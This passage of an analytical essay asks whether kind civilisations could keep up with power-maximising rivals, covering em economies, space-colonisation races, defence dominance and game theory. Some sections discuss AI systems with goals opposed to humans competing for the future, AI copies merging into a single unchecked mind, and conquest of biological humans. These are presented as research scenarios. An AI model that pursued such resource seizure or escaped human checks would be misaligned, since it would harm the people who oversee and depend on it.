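Some of this society would seem familiar to the people in the ethnographies. Hanson thinks poverty would push ems towards the values of farming societies, such as honour, order, hierarchy and religion, and that ems would trust their clans more than we trust our families. The casual ending of copies that remember a whole human life would probably shock most readers, as would the toil, the low pay and the exclusion of nearly all humanity from the workforce. Hanson anticipates such reactions and told MIT IDE that he was describing a likely scenario, not advocating it.

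### Suffering as a tool and as a by-product

Hanson doubts that em employers would often use pain to motivate workers, because this practice is extremely rare in advanced industrial jobs today. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), replied that it is rare because free workers can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution motivated them strongly. Hanson accepts that em slavery is possible but argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. People would then have less reason to own slaves, but cruelty would still be possible. Caplan also thinks that em makers would copy the most docile workaholics they could find, who might need few threats.

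Rival powers could also threaten each other. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, imagines a civilisation that threatens to torture many simulated copies of an opponent unless the opponent hands over some of its resources in space. A threat that works need not be carried out, and civilisations might deter threats by committing in advance to ignore them. But a civilisation that often made such threats would have a reason to carry out a few, so that its opponents believed the rest.

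Suffering could also become common without anybody wanting it. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes simulation as one possible source. A civilisation that wanted to know what aliens it might meet could simulate evolution on many planets, and most of the simulated animals would die in pain soon after birth. Another civilisation could simulate battles in fine detail before deciding whether to fight.

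Tomasik calls another possible source "suffering subroutines". Many useful programs learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour in response to rewards and penalties. If some of these programs worked in a way similar enough to how our brains produce pain, they might suffer. A large civilisation could run vast numbers of them because they were useful, and Tomasik fears that "profit and power may take precedence over pity". The civilisation's ultimate aims would make little difference, because even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to do science, run factories and coordinate large numbers of robots, and could use such programs for that work.

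Tomasik gives a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. One of his reasons is that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured more could run far more minds, so total suffering would probably rise unless hardly any of them suffered. Among a quadrillion minds, even a practice that tormented only one in ten thousand would have 100 billion victims, about twelve times the number of people now alive. Tomasik's estimate counts only suffering, however, which leaves open the possibility that happiness would grow much more.

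### Neglect of the weak and expansion by conquest

Cooperation protects those who have something to offer or can refuse to take part. Anthis expects the far future to contain many "small, weird minds" without political power, which others might have created and controlled from the start. Such minds could not bargain or leave. Their makers might build workers that cannot suffer, but that depends partly on whether the capacity to suffer turns out to be useful.

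Factory farming shows how this kind of neglect works. Anthis treats it as evidence both that great harm can be unintended and that people will knowingly tolerate it, since they could stop the practice and mostly choose not to. Many people who would be horrified to see a pig beaten in the street eat factory-farmed pork every week. A future with hidden victims might therefore shock its own inhabitants less than it would shock visitors.

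Conquest is harder to overlook. A power maximiser always wants more resources, and may eventually take them from others, including biological humans. Hanson hopes that ems would leave humans alone, since confiscating their wealth would threaten the legal and financial systems on which ems also relied. In his review for Econlib, Caplan points out that this restraint would have to hold over many generations. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk over about 100 generations would be roughly 40 per cent. Caplan argues that ems would think so fast that all those generations could pass in a single human year.

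The anthropological record suggests that not everyone abhors conquest. The scoring guide that Curry and colleagues used includes going to war to defend one's group as an example of group loyalty, and in earlier data that they cite, 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. Alfano and colleagues found a description of Bedouin for whom stealing an enemy's cattle was "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of", but they also found that the !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting. Most people would be appalled if another power conquered them, but far fewer may be appalled when their own side does the conquering, especially if the victims are distant and strange.

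### Empty, impoverished and suffering worlds

Shock alone doesn't show what is missing or wrong in a scenario. These scenarios fall into three kinds: worlds without value, worlds with less value than they could have, and worlds with large amounts of suffering. A civilisation can fit both of the last two kinds, for example if most of its members lead dull lives while a minority are in agony.

| Scenario | Kind of world | Assumption about consciousness |
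|---|---|---|
| Mindless outsourcers | Without value | Neither modules nor colonies of modules are conscious |
| All work and no fun | Less value than it could have | The workers are conscious |
| The em world | Disputed | Emulated brains are conscious |
| Suffering simulations and subroutines | Large amounts of suffering | Simulated animals or fairly simple programs can feel pain |
| Threats and torture | Large amounts of suffering | The victims are conscious, which is contested if they are digital |
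| Conquest of biological beings | Less value, large amounts of suffering, or both | None that is contested if the victims are human |

The em world is hard to judge because people disagree about whether short, hard-working lives like these are good. The judgement also depends on whether ems are conscious. Caplan complains that Hanson claims to set this question aside but quietly assumes that ems are as human as anyone else. If ems are not conscious, ending a spur harms nobody, and the em cities resemble Bostrom's uninhabited society, with some rich human retirees living outside them.

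How likely an empty future or widespread suffering seems depends partly on one's view of consciousness. If consciousness requires a mind organised much like ours, there is more reason to fear an empty future and less reason to fear suffering subroutines. If fairly simple programs can feel, emptiness is less likely, and there is more reason to expect suffering on an enormous scale. A person who is unsure can reasonably worry about both, but the same module cannot be both an unfeeling part of Bostrom's empty society and one of Tomasik's victims.

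## Could civilisations with kinder values keep up?

The two problems Carlsmith distinguished need different remedies. An agreement can end negative-sum competition, because everyone involved wants it to end, but it can't remove a disadvantage built into kinder values.

Suppose two civilisations are settling a region that holds 100 units of resources. One wants to build good lives with them, and the other wants to make paperclips. Racing burns 30 units as fuel. If both go slowly, each gets 50 units. If only one races, it takes 90 and has 60 left after fuel, while the other gets 10. If both race, each takes 50 and has 20 left. The table shows what a civilisation has at the end.

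| | Other side goes slowly | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly | 50 | 10 |
| Races | 60 | 20 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and finish with 20 units when they could have had 50. The paperclip maker has as much reason to regret this as its rival does. Carlsmith is optimistic that many such races can end in agreement, partly because better technology may make it easier to make binding promises.

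The promises would have to be made early. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, points out that while the economy around Earth is still growing fast, a later and richer fleet can overtake anyone who breaks a promise. Once that growth slows, colonists with a good head start are beyond the reach of threats or rewards from home.

A power maximiser that values the race itself would have no reason to make such promises, and Carlsmith advised against cooperating with a leopard.

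That verdict depends on what the maximiser wants, though. A maximiser that cared about how much it finally controlled, and not about how fast it grew, would prefer 60 units under a treaty to 20 after a race. The kind civilisation would also prefer the treaty, because it would get the remaining 40 units instead of 20. So it could reach a treaty with some power maximisers, but not with those that value speed or consumption for its own sake. Hanson's work on the space frontier gives some reason to expect the latter.

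### Why frontier colonists burn what they find

In Hanson's 1998 paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, colonists hop between "oases" such as stars. At each oasis they build up resources and then launch "seeds", probes that can found new colonies. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, since it is hard to see how anyone could police claims among probes that fly at a large fraction of the speed of light. At the very front, where every oasis is still free, the number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found is

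*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the stock of resources at launch, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that have to set out for one to arrive.

Suppose one seed in 100 survives the trip, and a colony waits until it can send 1,000. It founds ten new colonies. A rival that sent 100 seeds would found only one colony, but it could leave much earlier and be further ahead. If the rival's descendants keep doing this, their lead over everyone who waited will grow. The process stops only when *G* has fallen to 1, because below that the line dies out. At the front, an average of one seed from each colony then survives, and colonists have given up all their spare growth for speed.

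This race would waste enormous resources. Hanson calculates that, if the danger per light-year is constant and only one ordinary seed in a trillion arrives, halving that danger lets one in a million arrive. A million of these sturdier seeds would be worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones, so colonists at the front would spend up to a million times as many resources on each. A colony that set aside resources for concerts or hospitals would reach the next star after a rival had taken it.

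Hanson allows for a slower second wave of colonists, who would live on resources that grow too slowly to interest the first. If it travelled at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would cover about half the first wave's volume, since 0.79³ is roughly 0.49. The 2008 chapter gives more reason for hope, because selection at the front works only weakly against leaving anyone behind. A few colonists who stayed put could turn an abandoned region from "dead and empty to lively and full", and they might have almost any values. Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants, so he did not present the frontier as a firm forecast.

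### Racing first and building later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that kind colonists need not fall far behind. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast by postponing the happy lives until their probes have arrived at the most distant galaxies they can reach.

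Their only extra burden is a set of instructions. Any probe that can settle a galaxy by itself must already carry a capable AI, star charts and a vast library of technology. Shulman suggests that an order to build good lives later, or simply to obey messages that arrive from behind, might add one part in a billion to this data. Engines, fuel and shielding probably weigh far more than the data does, so he puts the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians fall behind by

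10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 0.01 light-years,

which is about 630 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An awkward gap between stars or a badly timed supernova would matter more.

The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede from us faster than near ones. Shulman assumes that only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable, so civilisations would run out of galaxies to reach before selection could act on such a small difference in speed. In an endless universe without this limit, the faster side would eventually surround the slower one and take everything beyond it.

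A penalty of 1 per cent changes the answer completely. The Eudaimonians would then fall behind by 100 million light-years, about forty times the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. How much territory they would lose depends on where the rivals start. In a simplified space that doesn't expand, the slower side is first to reach everything inside a sphere with a radius of about *d*/2*p*, where *d* is the distance between the two home worlds and *p* is the penalty. In the last column of the table, *d* is 10 light-years.

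| Speed penalty | Ground lost over 10 billion light-years | Radius of the slower side's territory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 5 trillion light-years |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light-years | 5 billion light-years |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 light-years | 5 million light-years |
| 1 in 100 | 100 million light-years | 500 light-years |

With Shulman's penalty, the sphere is far bigger than the reachable universe, so the two sides split the reachable universe almost evenly. With a penalty of 1 per cent, the Locusts confine the Eudaimonians to a small part of one galaxy. If the Locusts had to fly around the Eudaimonians' territory, they would take longer to surround it, but would still do so within a few million light-years.

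The same 1 per cent would hardly matter against a rival that started a billion light-years away, because the sphere would have a radius of 50 billion light-years. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that we may never meet aliens. If he is right, the rivals to worry about would be our own descendants, who would start close by.

Carrying some extra data would never slow a civilisation's advance by 1 per cent, but hesitation could. Suppose a probe takes ten years to reach the next star and another ten to build its successors. Pausing for ten weeks at each star, to check that the successors were sound or to spare an inhabited planet, would slow the advance by about 1 per cent. The speed of light offers some protection in flight, since no rival can travel much more than 1 per cent faster than a probe already moving at 99 per cent of light speed. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent also takes about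 three and a half times the energy. But as the table shows, a neighbour could do a great deal with a 1 per cent lead.

Shulman accepts that kind colonists would also have to burn resources when their rivals did. He expects them to burn a solar system early on if the extra speed gains them more resources than they burn, and to stop as the universe fills up and there is less left to claim. The last galaxies to be settled would survive intact, because nobody who wanted to use them would have a reason to burn them. This is a serious reply to the claim that Locusts must take nearly everything. But it also means that the Eudaimonians would have to behave much like Locusts for billions of years, and that an even split without any waste could be only half as good as having the universe to themselves.

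### Patience, mutation and the temptation to stop

Hanson agreed in the comments on Shulman's post that a group with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources, if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else and settled down only after falling too far behind to catch up. He added that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

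That seems right for a single probe that copies itself faithfully, but it is less clear for a civilisation that sends people along or lets each colony reconsider its orders. A colony that reached a beautiful star system after a million years of racing would have good reason, by its own values, to stop and enjoy it. Each stop would be harmless by itself, but if most kind colonies stopped, the Locusts would take the frontier.

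Another commenter worried that an occasional copying error could produce colonists who raced slightly harder and no longer valued happiness, and that their descendants would take over the colonisation front. Shulman had already argued in his post that error correction makes such mutations many orders of magnitude rarer in computers than in living things.

The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) notes that settlers in Hanson's model travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to act on, whereas a model in which probes fly straight to distant galaxies has few. Over 10 billion light-years, a line of probes passes through a billion generations if each hop covers 10 light-years, but only 1,000 if each hop covers 10 million. With a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful mutation in each generation, the first line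 would almost certainly suffer one, while the second would have a chance of about 0.1 per cent. A large civilisation would have many lines, so it would need a much lower mutation rate. Sandberg also cautions that the long-range model was not designed for speed, and that competition among the colonists might push them towards other strategies.

The same commenter asked why anybody would pay to launch probes for the sake of strangers' happiness. Shulman replied that the first launches would need huge resources, and that few people would support a plan to send out Locusts. He thought it would be easier to win support for probes that could provide defence, scientific knowledge or something else of value. The commenter was still unsure whether kind colonists could hold on to what they had settled, or would have to spend everything on weapons.

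### Copying a ruthless rival's strategy

Shulman's argument is an instance of a more general idea. Paul Christiano stated it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) for a contest between people and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. He supposed that whatever such a system could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want. The name comes from a proof about board games such as Hex. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any move and then steal that strategy.

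The proof works for Hex because both players want the same kind of victory and an extra move never hurts. The long-run future may lack both features. In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested treating the strategy-stealing assumption as a goal, since it seemed unjustified to expect strategy-stealing to succeed by default. Christiano answered that he had meant it as a premise for use in arguments. Carlsmith has since listed several ways it might be false.

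The clearest problem for a kind civilisation is wasteful speed. It can copy a Locust that burns a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, but then it can't use the galaxy it burned. If it had to burn 99 of every 100 galaxies to keep pace, it would have only one in every 100 left to use.

Moral constraints have a similar effect. Someone who refuses to lie, steal or attack without warning cannot copy a strategy that depends on those acts. This may be a small disadvantage in most years, but it may mean losing everything in a year when a surprise attack would decide the outcome.

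A kind civilisation would have reason to avoid some methods even without a rule against them, because they cause the harm it wants to prevent. If the fastest probes turned out to be ones that suffer, its people would count that suffering against whatever they gained, and their rivals would not. The same might be true of tyranny. Liberal democracies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith thinks this is weak evidence about the full range of possible political systems, some of which might be both nastier and stronger.

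A kind civilisation may also have to protect biological humans, and enemies could blackmail it by threatening them. Humans need air, food and a mild temperature, and most of them live on a planet whose position an enemy could predict millions of years ahead. A civilisation made up of software could keep spare copies of itself in many hidden places. Also, only a civilisation that cares whether its successors share its values has to spend resources on making sure they do.

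Persuasion could favour either side. Some values may be easier to spread than others, and a message can be made attractive in more ways if it doesn't have to be true. But Shulman's remark about rallying support suggests that power maximisers would be at a disadvantage while they needed ordinary people's help. That disadvantage would end once they could build their own workforce.

Caution may be a kinder civilisation's greatest disadvantage. Take two civilisations 10 light-years apart whose probes fly at almost the speed of light. If they launch together, each gets half of the sky. If one spends five extra years deciding whether its plans are wise, its share drops to about a quarter. If it spends ten, the other side's probes arrive before its own have left, and it gets nothing beyond its home. A reader of Carlsmith's talk considered such a race a threat comparable to Locusts, because it penalises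 reflecting before acting.

People can also fail to copy a strategy because they don't understand it or don't care enough about the distant future. Suppose humans and machines with alien goals start out equally rich. The machines devote everything to the distant future, while the humans devote 20 per cent to it and spend the rest on themselves. The humans would control only a sixth of the resources devoted to the distant future. Christiano thought this might give the machines a one-time advantage without changing the basic contest. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano also granted that people might hand their resources to a misguided AI that seemed like a good idea at the time, and said this failure probably belonged in his post.

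All this suggests that the assumption doesn't always hold, but a kind civilisation only has to keep up with the rivals that actually arise. Carlsmith admitted that his argument was a little unfair, because he could pick from all possible value systems the one that would be hardest to beat. A real rival might have scruples, dependants or doubts of its own. Some people want to ban the creation of power maximisers so that kind civilisations don't have to compete with them.

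### Does space favour the defender?

A plan to race first and build later fails if the kind civilisation can't keep what it has settled. To keep its territory, it would have to go on arming for as long as its rivals did, and a power maximiser might be willing to arm for ever. Defence dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, would let the kind civilisation stop arming.

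Suppose an attacker must use 100 units of resources to overcome one unit of defence. A civilisation with 50 units would then need only one of them, or 2 per cent, to hold off a rival that attacked with 100. If one unit of attack could overcome one unit of defence, the civilisation would need 100 units and would lose.

Hanson assumes in the 2008 chapter that defence is strong, because travel between stars takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use up far more than the oasis is worth. He adds that weapons for destroying an oasis from a distance might take few resources. A blackmailer might gain from threatening to use them, though an invader who wanted the oasis's resources would not.

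Beren Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* argues that war between civilisations that each fill a galaxy would mostly favour the defender. It opens by warning that Millidge is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific things. The extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) deals with invasion fleets. Launchers at home can speed the ships up, but the ships must carry fuel for braking because nobody at the other end will help them slow down. If each tonne of ship needed nine tonnes of fuel, the attackers would have to accelerate ten tonnes to deliver one.

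Other weapons are hard to use over long distances. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, and a laser beam fired from there could not correct its aim on the way. It could hit a star or a planet, whose position is predictable, but would probably miss a habitat that kept changing course. A projectile at 90 per cent of the speed of light could steer, but light from its launch would arrive about 280,000 years earlier, and a defender who saw that light would have time to push the projectile slightly off course.

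These advantages belong mainly to a civilisation that has already scattered itself among moving habitats, and humanity, on one planet, has none of them. Scattering could also reduce efficiency, because the most efficient large structures may be too unwieldy to dodge projectiles. An attacker with a much bigger economy might simply send more projectiles than anyone could deflect. All these calculations rely on known physics, but these civilisations would have had millions of years to learn more. Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident that space favours the defender, and that their confidence surprises him.

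One such person, the reader of his talk who put the chance of defence dominance at perhaps 80 per cent, concluded that letting power maximisers do as they liked might cost about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The sum behind this is

expected loss = P(defence wins) × loss if it does + P(defence does not win) × loss if it does not.

The 20 per cent figure holds only if the maximisers take nothing when defence is strong and everything when it isn't, and if whatever they take has no value. The first row below uses those assumptions. The other rows are illustrative.

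| Chance that defence is dominant | Loss if it is | Loss if it is not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% | 100% | 63% |

The assumption that strong defence reduces the loss to nothing is the hardest to accept. Strong defences protect whoever arrives first, so a power maximiser that won a quarter of the galaxies in the opening race would keep them. The loss could exceed the share of territory taken if the maximiser's worlds contained more misery than happiness, and would be smaller than that share if they contained things worth having.

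The estimate also leaves out vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads at nearly the speed of light. Someone who triggered it could destroy everything in its path without conquering anything, so the reader did not count it against defence dominance. The reader put the chance that it can be triggered at about 40 per cent.

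## Would competition preserve some of what people value?

How much humanity would lose to power maximisers depends partly on what their worlds would contain. In the keynote of 3 December 2025, Millidge argued that harsh competition gave people their values, challenging the gloomiest scenarios' assumption that competition eliminates everything that doesn't help an agent win.

Our ancestors lived close to subsistence for nearly all of their history, yet they evolved to love their friends, play games and resent cheats. Millidge thinks these drives helped them compete. Affection wins allies who help in a crisis. Play and curiosity lead animals to try new things and learn from them. Anger makes people punish those who break agreements, and envy makes them resist anyone becoming too powerful. Societies then built on these drives with ideas passed down through teaching, such as honour and justice.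 Millidge sees liberalism as another such invention, which let people with different beliefs work together and helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

This history shows that harsh competition does not always destroy what people value, but it is much weaker evidence about how often competition produces such things. Bostrom points out that if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, the survivors would still see an unbroken record of success in their own past. Similarly, only creatures that care about something can ask where their values came from, so they will always find that their own history produced values.

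Millidge also argues that many animals have similar drives and that cooperation has evolved many times. *A Better Ape*, as reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributes sympathy, loyalty and some form of altruism to both humans and modern apes, but it traces these traits to common ancestors, so they count as one origin rather than several. Although biologists have observed cooperation at practically every level of life, *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* describes the exchange of favours between individuals as rare in most social animals other than humans.

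A process that has produced good results so far may still be worth stopping. In ForeCast's podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith imagined small fish that create bigger fish, which then eat them. A middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced middle-sized fish and still have good reason not to create a big one. When a reader made a related objection to the keynote, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness and claimed only that it can.

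### When does cooperation pay?

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation, shows why even a selfish agent might treat others well. Two traders each choose whether to cooperate or defect (cheat). *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* gives a version in which each earns €3 if both cooperate and €1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns €5 and the other gets nothing. As in the race between two civilisations, each trader earns more in a single meeting by defecting, whatever the other does.

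Repeated meetings change this. Suppose one trader plays "tit for tat", the strategy that won a famous computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. Let *w* be the probability, after each round, that the two will meet again. Using the method in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, the other trader can expect to earn

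- 3/(1 − *w*) by always cooperating
- 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) by always defecting, which brings €5 once and €1 in each later round

Cooperating is better if *w* is more than 1/2. But a trader could also defect every other round, earning €5 and nothing alternately, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *w*²). Steady cooperation beats that only if *w* is more than 2/3, which means an average of more than three rounds.

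| Chance of meeting again | Average number of rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | €4.3 | €5.4 | €5.5 |
| 60% | 2.5 | €7.5 | €6.5 | €7.8 |
| 90% | 10 | €30 | €14 | €26.3 |

No strategy is best against every opponent, although Millidge calls a forgiving version of tit for tat the optimal one. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, distinguish generous "partner" strategies, which do well in large populations, from "rival" strategies, which never let the other player get ahead and do well in head-to-head matches. They also found strategies that are both partners and rivals. Still, generosity might do better in a future with many competitors than in one with two giant powers.

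### Six conditions for values like ours

Millidge doesn't expect cooperative values to evolve everywhere, and lists six conditions that favour them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain a bully | The strongest agent dictates terms |
| Gains from trade | Both sides profit from cooperating | An agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have little to offer each other |
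| Possible defection | Loyalty and indignation help to prevent cheating | Agents still cooperate but no longer need these values |
| Memory and reputation | Someone who cheats now pays for it later | Every meeting is like a first and last meeting, so cheating pays |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate and coordinate | Cooperation on a large scale becomes difficult |
| Limited computation | "Do not steal" is easier to follow than a fresh calculation each time | Agents work out exactly when betrayal would pay |

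The first condition may be the hardest to maintain. Suppose one trader is strong enough to seize most of what it wants, so it earns €4 instead of €1 when both defect. If it always defects, it earns €5 in the first round and €4 in every later one, compared with €3 a round from cooperating. It therefore never has a selfish reason to cooperate, however long the relationship lasts.

Millidge replies that being more powerful than any single rival is far from being more powerful than all of them combined. An agent with 30 per cent of the world's military strength is stronger than any one of seven rivals with 10 per cent each, but weaker than any four of them together.

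Experiments suggest that milder inequality can also affect cooperation. In *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*, people contributed an average of 9.0 units to a group account when inequality was weak and 5.1 when it was strong. But Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, found that inequality can raise a group's total payoff if returns grow in proportion to contributions, though it lowers the payoff if contributions have to reach a threshold. These results are only weak evidence about agents that could rob or kill one another.

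Millidge thinks AI systems might cooperate much better than people, because they could share thoughts directly, remember every past dealing and read one another's code. But these abilities could also destroy the balance of power. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would try to take the throne, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge accepts that minds might keep merging until only one is left, with nobody to hold it in check.

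Distance limits this process. Light takes minutes to cross a structure built around a star, so a single mind of that size might have one thought every few minutes. A mind spread across several stars would need years for each thought. Its distant parts would have to act independently and might develop different aims, which could restore some of the balance.

### Being rare as an advantage

Competition may also keep the world varied. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. Millidge attributes this partly to limited energy, which prevents any organism from being the best at everything. Millidge also points to frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which shrinks its advantage and helps rare types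 with different strengths.

Suppose a new strategy has a growth advantage of 10 per cent when very rare, and loses two percentage points for every tenth of the population that adopts it. The advantage disappears when half the population has adopted the strategy. If the strategy spreads further, its rivals grow faster than it does, and its share falls back to half.

This mechanism protects different ways of competing, which might all serve the same aim. Thousands of species of plankton can coexist in an ocean, for example, without any friendship among them. The mechanism also doesn't help a trait that is a disadvantage however rare it is. Ems that stop work to play music are at the same disadvantage whether they make up 1 per cent of the population or 99 per cent. For the mechanism to protect them, they would need some compensating advantage that grows as they become rarer.

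### Competence and correlation

In human history, power has often gone together with things people value, such as knowledge and trust. Selecting very strongly for one trait can weaken this kind of link. Lewis (2015) explains this in *Why the tails come apart* using the example of basketball. Tall people tend to be better at it, but the tallest people are rarely the best players. Agility and coordination matter too, and so few people are extremely tall that the group is unlikely to include anyone with outstanding agility. Many more people are merely very tall, so some of them will also have outstanding agility and coordination.

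Suppose that power and kindness have a correlation of 0.5 across 10,000 possible civilisations, and that both are normally distributed. The most powerful civilisation would be nearly 4 standard deviations above average in power, but we should expect it to be only about 2 above average in kindness. Between 200 and 300 of the others would be kinder than that.

Carlsmith told ForeCast that the most powerful thing is likely to be neutral on joy, beauty and love, because even when two traits are correlated, whatever ranks highest on one usually doesn't rank highest on the other. That statistical pattern supports a weaker conclusion, since the winner in this example is still much kinder than average. For Carlsmith's conclusion to hold, selection must break the correlation itself, which can happen when competitors are free to redesign the whole system. For example, friendly shopkeepers may sell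 more than rude ones, but a competitor can replace the shopkeeper with a vending machine that also sells drinks at night.

Competition is therefore fairly likely to preserve something people value if nobody can be highly competent without it, but strong competition will tend to remove it if a rival could get the same benefits another way with fewer resources.

Of the things people value, knowledge seems the most likely to survive competition, since power maximisers would need it to build their spaceships. But they might have no use for poetry or the history of extinct peoples. Carlsmith also imagines a branch of mathematics in which being wrong made an agent more powerful. Selection for power could then produce minds that were wrong about that branch and right about everything else.

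**Consciousness** might also accompany competence. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any intelligent agent that can model and examine itself would be conscious. If so, a world of power maximisers would at least contain conscious beings. But Bostrom's outsourcing scenario suggests that competence might not require such agents, because a network of specialised modules could do the same work.

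It is harder to argue that competition would preserve **pleasure**. Carlsmith suggests that pleasure may be closely tied to agents getting what they want, and power maximisers would still want things. But pain can guide behaviour as well as pleasure can, and a worker who is never satisfied may achieve more than a contented one. So even if competition ensured that feelings survived, the bad ones might outweigh the good.

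Much of a gazelle's **beauty** comes from its being built to run, which gives some hope that other efficient things will be beautiful too. Carlsmith is not very impressed by the beauty of missiles or factories, though. On ForeCast, he suggested that the technology of a power-maximising world would be astonishingly intricate but might also be grey. The hope for beauty also depends on there being someone who will take the time to appreciate it.

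Frequency-dependent selection favours **variety**, and Carlsmith thinks unrestrained competition could produce a teeming, changing ecosystem instead of endless copies of one design. Specialisation could add to this variety. Millidge compares minds that become parts of larger minds to liver cells, which can be very unlike other cells because they have only one job. But such minds might be much narrower than human ones, so individual lives could become less varied even if the world as a whole became more varied.

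### Friendship for its own sake

The dispute over **love** depends on a distinction, drawn by a reader in response to the keynote, between caring about a friend for the friend's own sake and behaving like a friend because it is useful. The second kind of friendship lasts only while it is useful. Millidge suggests that agents with limited computing power would stick to general rules of decency, but the reader replied that people change useful habits all the time. Someone who has used the same appointment calendar for five years can switch to a better one after a moment's thought. If decency were only a habit of that kind, a clever agent would drop it as easily.

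Human evolution provides some evidence that real caring can outcompete pretended caring. The AI researcher Nate Soares presents this case in *niceness is unnatural* before arguing against it. Sociopaths have not taken over the human population, because people are good at spotting those who want to make a deal but don't care about them. An ally who will stay loyal even at a loss is worth more than one who is always looking for a chance to leave. Digital minds that could inspect each other might find it even easier to prove that they care.

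Soares replies that caring is only one way to win trust. An agent could also have a long record of honesty, make its thoughts easy to read or merge with its allies. He adds that human empathy may depend on a quirk of our brains, which perhaps use the same machinery to imagine other people's pain as to feel our own. A mind with a different design might respond to the same competitive pressures without anything like empathy. Millidge's case seems weakest here, because competition gives agents a strong reason to be trustworthy but less reason to care about others as promises become easier to verify.

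### Would anyone still dance?

Play and art raise a similar problem because they seem to waste time and energy. People danced and told jokes in the Pleistocene, so these habits aren't just a side effect of modern wealth. Bostrom considers the theory that they are costly signals, which are hard to fake and so reveal qualities that others can't easily observe. For example, only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of a large tail, so a peahen who prefers large tails tends to get a healthy mate.

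Suppose an agent gains 10 units if others believe it is strong, and a display uses up 4 units for a strong agent and 12 for a weak one. A strong agent that puts on the display gains 6 units overall, while a weak one would lose 2, so only strong agents do it and others can trust it as a sign of strength. Competition would preserve music if singing were such a display.

Bostrom gives three reasons for doubting that this would last:

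1. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and advanced minds may reproduce by copying themselves. This leaves displays that impress allies or employers, however.
2. Advanced minds may have better ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already look at bank statements more than at designer suits. In the example above, a reliable audit that cost 1 unit would leave the strong agent 9 ahead instead of 6, so it would stop singing.
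3. The displays that survive may have no value in themselves. The Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest held ceremonies at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. Bostrom asks whether future signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

The second reason seems the most damaging, because it applies to every kind of display. Its force depends on whether auditors can measure everything that matters. They could easily check how much memory a mind has, but the best way to find out whether it is inventive may be to watch it invent something.

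### Those with nothing to offer

Even if competition preserved all these things among the strong, it might do nothing for anyone else. Agents cooperate with those who can help or hurt them, and biological humans might eventually be able to do neither. One reader of Millidge's talk observed that human cooperation arose among beings of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Another compared the machines' future to a world made up only of corporations. The corporations could trust one another and honour their agreements, but the reader would regard that world as dead. Millidge accepts that cooperation need not include humans.

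The same problem can arise among people. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) gave 336 participants different amounts of money and made some more productive than others. Being able to choose partners makes cooperation more likely but can also widen the gap between rich and poor, because those with less to contribute are less attractive partners.

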